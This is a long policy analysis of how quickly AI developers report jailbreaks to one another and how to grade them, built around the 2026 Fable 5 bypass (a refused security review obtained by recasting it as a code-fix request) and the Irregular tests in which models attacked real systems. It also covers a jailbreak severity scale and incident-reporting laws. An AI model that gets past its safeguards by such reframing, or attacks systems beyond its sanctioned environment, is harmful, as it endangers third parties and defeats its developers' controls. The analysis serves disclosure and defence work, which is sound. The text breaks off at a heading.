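Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. Anthropic added strong safeguards to Fable to keep those abilities from the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

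Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the newly released Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon was unusually well placed to test the model because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, hosts its models, and was in the first group of companies to use an earlier Mythos model to find flaws in their own software.

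The government heard about it partly by chance. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other developers' leading models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

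| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Earliest emergence on the public model |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon's researchers find the bypass | Detection |
| Probably by 11 June, at the latest 12 June | Amazon's report reaches Anthropic | Notification of the developer |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials and Bessent | Notification of the government |
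| By the evening of 12 June | Anthropic finds that other public models can spot the same flaws | Verification by the developer |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export control order reaches Anthropic | |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Mitigation by withdrawal |
| Mid-June to 30 June | Anthropic, Amazon and the government review the evidence | Joint verification |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | |
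| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safety classifier | Mitigation by repair |

The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Poireault (2026) gives 19 days in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, which is the time until the public got the model back.

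### When did Anthropic know?

Anthropic didn't say in either of its statements on the episode when Amazon's report arrived. If Amazon was testing the released model, the report arrived no earlier than 9 June. It arrived no later than 12 June, because Anthropic said that day that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the written report presumably came from Amazon.

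Two further accounts suggest an earlier date within that range. Herrera and Nolan place Amazon's notice before Jassy's calls on 11 June. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, wrote that Anthropic had privately sent her the paper for an opinion and that nobody had expected the export controls, which suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order arrived. Notification therefore came at most three days after detection, and probably less than two.

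Sources describe the paper's origin differently. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), calls the document Moussouris read the White House's report. If the White House had supplied it, Anthropic's claim to have received only verbal evidence would be wrong. But Axios and Fortune (2026) both identify it as Amazon's, and The Atlantic may have meant the report the White House relied on.

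Anthropic seems to have known more about the bypass than the government told it. By the evening of 12 June, the company had seen a demonstration and had checked whether other public models could find the same flaws. The government's letter contained no specifics, so Anthropic had to argue about how serious a finding was without being certain that both sides were reading the same report. A shared case number, or a copy of the report attached to the order, would have removed that doubt with almost no effort.

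### Two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks also alleged that Amodei had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

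Anthropic's account starts later in the day. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier sign that the government considered the matter a national security threat.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have spent the morning discussing a jailbreak without calling it a threat to national security, and Anthropic could have heard those conversations as a technical disagreement. Neither side disputes that Anthropic knew about the bypass and considered it minor. It is still uncertain whether anyone made a clear request, with a deadline and a reason, before 1 pm.

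On either account, Anthropic had too little time to fix the model instead of withdrawing it, because it would have had to test and deploy any new classifier. With 90 minutes, it could only withdraw the model or refuse. Even if talks began at dawn, it had less than a day. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by moving to fix the flaw or pausing access. That complaint is more reasonable, because Anthropic could have paused access at any time.

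Albergotti also reports, citing one unnamed source, that the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how the government came to suspect this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, the government had a misuse finding that may have been more urgent than the jailbreak, and it apparently did not share it with Anthropic, which could have searched its records for the group. That delay would have been much worse than any in the table, but a single anonymous source is not enough to establish that it happened.

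The speed of the order is also a poor guide to how fast a government normally reacts to a jailbreak, because part of the government already wanted to act when Amazon's finding arrived. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 was released. Officials were already uneasy about how many organisations had access to Mythos, including one with suspected ties to China.

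### How serious was the bypass?

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris gave the fullest outside description of Amazon's research. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

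Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day, and Moussouris thinks a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. Moussouris has designed disclosure programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the assessment. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Other security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls had not read it.

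To support its argument, Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The test is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the flaws were simple enough for less capable models to find. The government was presumably worried about harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that those models can't. To check this, testers would need to use the same approach on difficult targets and compare Fable 5 with weaker models. Anthropic does say that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached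 only into Fable 5's safety margin.

Moussouris goes too far in denying that there was a bypass. Fable 5 refused one request, then did much the same work when it was described differently, so the safeguard did not block what Anthropic had set it to block. Anthropic's officials initially told the administration that the finding revealed no flaw in the safety systems, but the company later called it a bypass and repaired it. The evidence supports Anthropic and Moussouris on severity, which matters more. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the original and the improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. That judgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency order against the original version.

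Some relevant details also came out gradually. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned a small number of minor flaws that were already publicly known. Its post of 30 June added the exploit code. Weaker models turned out to be able to write the code too, but an official who heard about it on 11 June without knowing that could reasonably have been alarmed.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, so an attacker repeating it would need more than 100 attempts, on average, to get one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The 99% figure applies only to the original technique, and the laboratory fixes described earlier were much weaker against new variants.

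Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The fix seems to work, at least against the original technique, but Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders, since Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can say whether the fix was worth it.

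The repair took at most the 18 days that the controls lasted, and probably much less. Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had ended without an agreement by the following Tuesday. The Miami Herald reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The 18 days therefore include negotiation, training, government testing and approval. Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready, but if it was ready within a week, most of the delay was political.

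Taking Fable 5 offline protected people long before that, because nobody could then use the bypass on it. The remaining delay hurt its legitimate users rather than potential victims. If a developer keeps its model running during a repair, potential victims stay exposed until the repair is finished, so the repair time matters much more to them.

After the episode, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It gave no deadline in hours or days, and did not include rival developers in its promise to notify.

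### Did other developers get a warning?

On 12 June, Anthropic publicly explained why it had withdrawn Fable 5, describing the bypass in a sentence and naming GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of ability. OpenAI could therefore have known about the bypass within hours of Fable 5 going offline. By 15 June, newspapers had published the wording of the key request.

This early publicity did little damage because the vulnerable model was already offline. It also did little to protect anyone, since other models did the same work without a bypass and their developers had not tried to prevent it. But if a jailbreak had unlocked dangerous abilities in several companies' models, publishing its wording before those companies had fixed their models could have helped attackers more than defenders.

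At least five other companies called the administration, which suggests that concerns about Fable 5 were circulating among companies within three days of its release, perhaps informally. But Axios doesn't name the companies or say how they became worried. They may have heard about Amazon's work, found problems of their own, or had commercial reasons to call.

### Irregular and its four clients

The failure in Irregular's tests was in containment and did not require a jailbreak. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions said they were in a simulation. The models then attacked real systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, and Meta's model hacked a third party's service.

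According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the incidents happened in May and Irregular told the affected developers in late July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then made them public separately over about seven weeks. Google was last, on about 18 September, which puts the first announcement near the end of July. By 11 August, three of the incidents were public, and Ofonagoro (2026) had reported the connection between them in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*.

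Irregular gave notice of the incidents 7 to 13 weeks after they happened, depending on the exact dates. That is a long time for a problem that could just as easily affect the next test. The delay may not all be Irregular's fault, because the firm may have taken weeks to notice what had happened. We can't separate slow detection from slow notification without the date its staff first saw evidence of a breach.

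The public dates are a misleading guide to how quickly the developers heard. Google confirmed its incident 16 to 20 weeks after the event. But Google had received private notice seven or eight weeks before that confirmation, so it had that much longer to change how it tested its models. The dates of public communication in the worldwide outbreak studies have the same weakness.

Slow public disclosure can still matter to people outside the private channel. Another developer that used a similar test environment could have checked that environment's internet connection as soon as it knew the cause. Four separate announcements also made the incidents look like independent failures. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of their models would be evidence about the models' abilities, whereas one badly configured environment is mainly a supplier problem. Each developer could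 see its own incident, but Irregular was in a position to see all four. It did not publicly confirm that they were the same issue until September.

### Comparing the lags

| Lag | Fable 5 bypass | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| From the earliest possible date of the problem to private notice to the developer | At most 3 days | About 7 to 13 weeks |
| From private notice to the first public account | At most 3 days | Probably less than 2 weeks |
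| From private notice to the last developer's public account | At most 3 days, with only one developer involved | About 7 to 8 weeks |
| From private notice to withdrawal of the model | At most 3 days | Does not apply |
| From private notice to a repaired model in public use | About 19 to 22 days | Does not apply |

Under the 7-1-7 rules for outbreaks, the Fable 5 case would pass on detection, since Amazon found the bypass within a week of release. It may have passed on notification, but confirming that would require the exact date of Amazon's notice. It would fail on response, because the last step, the repaired model, took about three weeks. Irregular's case would fail overall whatever its missing dates are, because detection and notification took at least seven weeks in total and the rules allow eight days.

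Two incidents can't establish a typical lag for the industry, and these two were unusual. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, had staff who knew its models, and had a chief executive who could reach the Treasury Secretary in a day. An independent researcher who found the same bypass might have waited much longer for an answer. Both incidents also became international news, so they may have been more serious, or more political, than the findings that companies exchange privately.

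Still, the Fable 5 case shows that a finding can get from one company to another within three days, even when the companies then disagree about what it means. Irregular's case shows that a direct business relationship doesn't guarantee anything like that speed. In both cases, a tester informed the developer of the model it had tested, which is easier than informing a competitor. Amazon didn't have to persuade Anthropic that the bypass worked on Anthropic's model, whereas a developer that warns a rival may not know whether the rival's model is vulnerable.

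Neither case began with criminal misuse. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to harm, and Irregular's models were following test instructions. The incidents therefore don't show how long a developer takes to notice real misuse, or to tell a rival about a user it has banned. The nine days that Alder took to call Birch after confirming its jailbreak remain an assumption, because only the companies' own records could supply a comparable date for a real pair of competitors.

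## Which findings should trigger a report?

Rivals would soon ignore a developer that warned them about every odd answer from its model, but a warning sent only after a jailbreak had hurt somebody would come too late. The industry has begun to write severity scales that could help developers choose a threshold between these extremes. The main laws in the EU, California and New York mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

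### Too many reports or too few

Suppose Birch has a team that can check two warnings a day. If other developers send one a day, the team checks each warning on the day it arrives. If they send three a day and the team takes them in order, the backlog grows by one a day. After 20 working days, a new warning waits 10 working days before anyone looks at it. That wait would use up the entire nine-day head start that the early warning gave in the model above.

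There are enough jailbreaks to cause such a queue. In one test, Timm and colleagues found nearly 450 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, which would take one person about a working year to check at half a day each. But they assembled all of these jailbreaks from the same 67 building blocks, and Peng and colleagues could block most attacks of a given type after seeing one example. A developer could therefore send its peers one report per technique, with an example, and they would lose little.

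The drawback of a high threshold is harder to see, because nobody outside the company hears about findings that fall below it. A developer that waits for several users to try the same jailbreak before reporting it will lose time, as African health authorities did when they needed several cases to declare an outbreak.

The threshold for reporting should be lower when the potential harm is greater. Suppose a false alarm costs each of five recipients $1,000 in staff time, or $5,000 in total. If a useful warning would prevent $20,000 of phishing losses, a developer should send it only if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. If it would prevent $10 million of damage, a chance just over 1 in 2,000 is enough. These figures are invented and leave out the backlog that false alarms create. Still, a single threshold for all findings would be a mistake. For the gravest findings, a developer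 could be right to send warnings even if nearly all of them turned out to be false alarms.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been writing with other companies (Mitchell, 3 July 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale has five bands: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

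To place a jailbreak in a band, a scorer rates it on four axes.

| Axis | What the scorer rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different kinds of attack |
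| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Already public |

The capability gain and ease of weaponization axes are easy to confuse. The first depends on how useful the output is to someone who already knows hacking, and the second depends on how much prompting skill the attacker needs. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the few answers that work is still doing much of the expert's job.

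If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Adding makes sense for a scale on which each point multiplies the danger. For example, if each point tripled the danger, two extra points would mean a ninefold increase, whichever axes they came from.

A total can also hide an extreme value. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that gives expert-level help with only one software flaw, and only after a lot of skilled prompting, might score 4 on capability gain and 0 on everything else, for a total of 4. A jailbreak that scores 2 on every axis gets 8. If every bank uses the flawed software, the first jailbreak is probably more dangerous.

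In such cases, Anthropic uses judgment to raise the level but never to lower it. It gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output that is severe enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

The rule is a sensible guard against a company dismissing an embarrassing finding as minor at the last minute, but a scorer who wants a low level can still get one by giving low scores on the axes.

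### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Two cases are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and assume that no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have been serious then. The third case is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three cases.

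A new assessment against newer tools can produce a lower score. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, which limits what a scorer may do with the result of one assessment. For reporting, the lower score is mostly right, because blocking a jailbreak prevents little harm if free tools can already do what it unlocks.

But the choice of baseline matters a lot, and the developer usually makes it. In June, Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same flaws. The capability gain axis turns that argument into a scoring rule. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had a strong interest in getting it accepted.

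A worse problem arises when one jailbreak works on several models. Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever attackers can already use, including comparable AI systems open to the public. Alder could therefore score its own finding as zero gain, because the jailbroken versions of Birch's model and a third company's model give the same help. Birch and the third company could do the same. All three would then treat the jailbreak as informational, even though it is the kind of finding they most need to share. Scorers could avoid this by leaving out of the comparison any model that the same jailbreak unlocks.

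Discoverability is also an awkward guide to whom to warn. A public jailbreak gets the full score, which fairly reflects the danger today. But a private warning is more useful while the technique is still secret, when the score is lowest. A developer deciding whether to warn its peers should treat a low score as a sign that there is still time to warn them, and shouldn't let it keep the finding below the threshold.

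### What a severity score leaves out

In November 2026 the FMF proposed its own scale. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a "CVSS-style rating system" that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The criteria in the headline match three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, may be missing only because the headline is short.

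The Frontier Model Forum's members would benefit from a common severity scale, because their existing agreement sorts information by kind. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the agreement they signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Jailbreaks are given as an example of vulnerabilities, a category that includes both trivial and catastrophic bypasses.

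A scale becomes a reporting rule only when each band specifies who must be told and by when. Anthropic's draft specifies neither, so a company could grade a jailbreak as CJS-4, tell nobody, and still be following the draft.

Software security has already tried tying deadlines to severity scores, with poor results. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), US federal agencies used CVSS severity scores for years to decide how quickly to repair flaws. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is reachable from outside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method called SSVC, which was designed to consider such factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS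 can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Resilient Cyber also cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The blog's writer has criticised CVSS for years and is a founding member of AIVSS, another scoring project for AI flaws, so this may be the harshest reading of the evidence. The basic point still applies to jailbreaks. If Alder has a CJS-3 jailbreak that only its own testers know about and a CJS-1 jailbreak that a criminal group is using against hospitals this week, it should probably call Birch about the CJS-1 jailbreak first.

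The severity of a jailbreak also depends on how the recipient's customers use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in the chatbot is an emergency when the model has that kind of access. The developer that finds the jailbreak often can't tell which kind of system its peers' customers are running, which is a reason to keep the reporting threshold fairly low and let recipients judge the local risk.

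This suggests using the score mainly to decide how fast to send a report, and withholding only the lowest-scoring findings. A developer could send same-day warnings about anything in CJS-3 or CJS-4 and anything already in harmful use, and send the rest, except CJS-0 findings, in a weekly batch. If one of the three warnings Birch receives each day is labeled urgent, its team can check that one the same day, however long the backlog grows. The less urgent reports would still pile up, so Birch would eventually have to hire people, check only a sample of the batch or ask its peers to raise the minimum score for the weekly batch.

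### What the law requires

Imagine that on 1 June Alder's own testers find a universal jailbreak. It makes the model give detailed help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the company has found no evidence in its records that anyone has used it for harm. Under the incident-reporting rules in the EU, California and New York, Alder almost certainly doesn't have to report it to anybody.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Alder's jailbreak has not led to any of these.

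The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, defines "undue delay" in days. In the final text of July 2025, the first report is due 2 days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. Nobody has broken into Alder's systems or taken anything, so it would be hard to argue that the jailbreak is a cybersecurity breach.

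Companies are likely to build their procedures around the same kind of event. A template safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on their severity. A company could adopt it in full and still have no deadline for reporting a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone.

Alder's discovery might still reach the AI Office by one route under the code. A company that signs the code must give the office a report on each model explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well meet that test. But the company has a "reasonable" time to make the update, not a fixed number of days from discovery, and the update goes to the AI Office, not to Birch.

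California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
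- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt, and it concerns deception by the model, whereas in Alder's case a person deceived the model. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for telling an authority such as the police about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the event is already a critical safety incident.

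New York came closest to covering the example. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could plausibly have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to a list of incidents much like California's.

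| Rules | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | Alder's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No incident report, but possibly an updated model report |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No report |
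| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Similar to California's | New York State | 72 hours, from 2027 | Probably no report |

Even real harm may not trigger a report in the US. Suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the EU code, Alder would have 10 days to report this after learning that its model was involved. In California, Alder would probably have no duty to report the death, because one death isn't a catastrophe as the law defines it, nobody stole the weights, and the criminal controlled the model throughout.

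None of these laws requires Alder to tell Birch, either before or after harm occurs. California's emergency office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be much too slow and too general to help another lab fix its model.

Legislators have a good reason to wait for harm, because a death or a stolen file of weights is easier to define than a dangerous possibility, and a vague duty could overwhelm a small state office with reports. But the IHR's four questions cover the risk of spread as well as the damage done, so a country may have to report an outbreak while it is still small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises legislators to begin with the outcome they want, design thresholds to suit it, and replace the measure itself when it stops working. The present triggers are adequate for learning from disasters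 but a poor choice for preventing misuse on other companies' models.

A severity scale could make an earlier trigger precise enough to write into law. For example, a legislature could require notice of any CJS-4 jailbreak within 72 hours. That would also give developers a much stronger reason to rate a jailbreak CJS-3 instead.

### Developers grade their own failures

Developers have reasons to score the severity of findings low even without such a law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They say each developer grades reports against its own private criteria, so a top-severity finding at one company may hardly matter at another. In their experience, even when an established testing organisation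 reports a problem, companies listen but dispute its severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who reports jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models, have seen the problem firsthand, but from one side. People who find jailbreaks also have an interest in the grade, because a high one brings credit and sometimes a larger reward. The disagreement over the Fable 5 bypass shows that honest assessments can differ widely, and it would be wrong to assume that the developer is always the one distorting the grade.

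Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading findings for now, but eventually hand grading to an independent body. They first want each company to publish its criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to check whether a finding meets them. A finder who disagrees with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to sign off, and the decision should be counted in published statistics. A company that habitually gives low grades would then become known for it.

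The proposal seems good for disputes between a company and an outside finder, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks that a company's own staff discover, like Alder's on 1 June. Nobody outside the company knows about these, so nobody outside can appeal. An auditor could check a sample of old internal findings and publish how often it would have given a higher grade. The audit would come too late to help with any particular warning, but it might make later grading more honest.

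Appeals also take time, and urgent warnings can't wait for them. A simple solution is to let the higher of the two grades set the speed of the first warning and settle the disagreement afterward. Some warnings will then be treated as more urgent than they are. Based on the earlier arithmetic, that seems acceptable for grave findings but not for phishing.

Another difficulty is who owns the scale. Resilient Cyber expects people to doubt any scale owned by the companies it applies to, and would prefer one owned by an established security standards group such as OWASP, which hosts AIVSS. Moving the scale to such a group would help people trust the criteria, but it wouldn't change who assigns the scores.

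*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies set hazard levels for AI, similar to those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would check each company's safeguards. The levels would apply to models, not to individual jailbreaks, so somebody would still have to grade each finding. But a developer would have more trouble calling a jailbreak minor if the government had already put the affected model in the highest hazard level.

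### Biological and chemical misuse

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse, but safeguards fail in other fields too. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with biological weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2%. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% on Gemini and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 11 attempts at the biological requests on Gemini, or about 50 at the chemical requests on Astra. One success in such a test may be far from a usable weapon, so a severity scale for these fields would be valuable.

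Anthropic's axes would need changes to suit biology. A jailbreak that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth, but help with a single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. Ease of weaponization measures how much skill with AI models an attacker needs, but a would-be bioterrorist may find the laboratory work much harder than the prompting. Capability gain is also harder to check in biology. Nobody can safely test a model's instructions for making a pathogen the way they can test whether a scanner finds Log4Shell, so scorers would have to rely on expert opinion. Scorers could raise the score in some of these cases, but the scale is a poor guide if they have to overrule it for the most serious findings.

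Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the joint effort to other catastrophic risks, and mention BioTIER as an existing standard that a biological scale could draw on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include 2025 briefs on biosafety thresholds and on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations. The briefs cover what models can do and how to report test results, so they could inform a capability gain axis but would help less with the other axes.

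A scale is also useful only if someone reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, but takes reports of biological and chemical ones through a programme that researchers must apply to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 episode, not to the relative risks.

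The CJS scale also does not cover misuse without a jailbreak, such as the cases in which attackers claimed to have permission, because there is no technique to score. The account details from such a case could still help Birch find the same person on its own service. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for misuse findings, based on what the person was trying to do, how close they came to succeeding and whether they are likely to try another company's model.

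## How much checking should come before a warning?

A finding that looks serious enough to report can still turn out to be wrong, but checking it takes time, and other developers can't protect themselves until they hear about it. A developer should usually send a short notice about the most serious findings within hours and let experts finish checking afterward. It can check minor findings before reporting them.

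### What checking involves

Somebody first has to reproduce the jailbreak. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt proves little. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures. OpenAI's safety bug bounty accepts attacks that hijack an AI agent only if they work at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for paying rewards but too high for warnings, since an attacker can retry an attack that fails.

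The tester also needs the same setup as the finder. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open-ended box.

The next step is to judge whether the answer is correct and dangerous. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Their automated checker splits an answer into steps and looks up each one on the web, which takes about half a minute and costs about 20 cents per answer. The checker probably works less well for advanced weapons, where the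 correct answer may not be public. Wu and colleagues also accept that a model should refuse some requests, such as those about biological weapons, whether or not its answer would be correct. A wrong answer to such a request still shows that the safeguard failed, and the next attempt may produce a correct one.

An answer's danger also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, which Anthropic's severity scale scores as capability gain. For software, a tester can check this by running other models on the same code, but biology requires someone who knows what the literature and a competent student can already provide.

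The last step is to try the jailbreak on other models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran the same automated attacks on three Anthropic models and found that the models had largely different weaknesses. Requests for help developing exploits succeeded in 21.9% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 but in no attempts on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. If a jailbreak fails on one of Birch's models, Birch still has to test the others.

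Reproducing a jailbreak and testing it on other systems requires little more than access and computing time. But few people can judge whether a biological protocol or a new exploit would work, and how much it adds to what an attacker already has. A developer that insists on a complete check before warning others may therefore spend most of the delay waiting for these specialists.

### How far to trust automated judges

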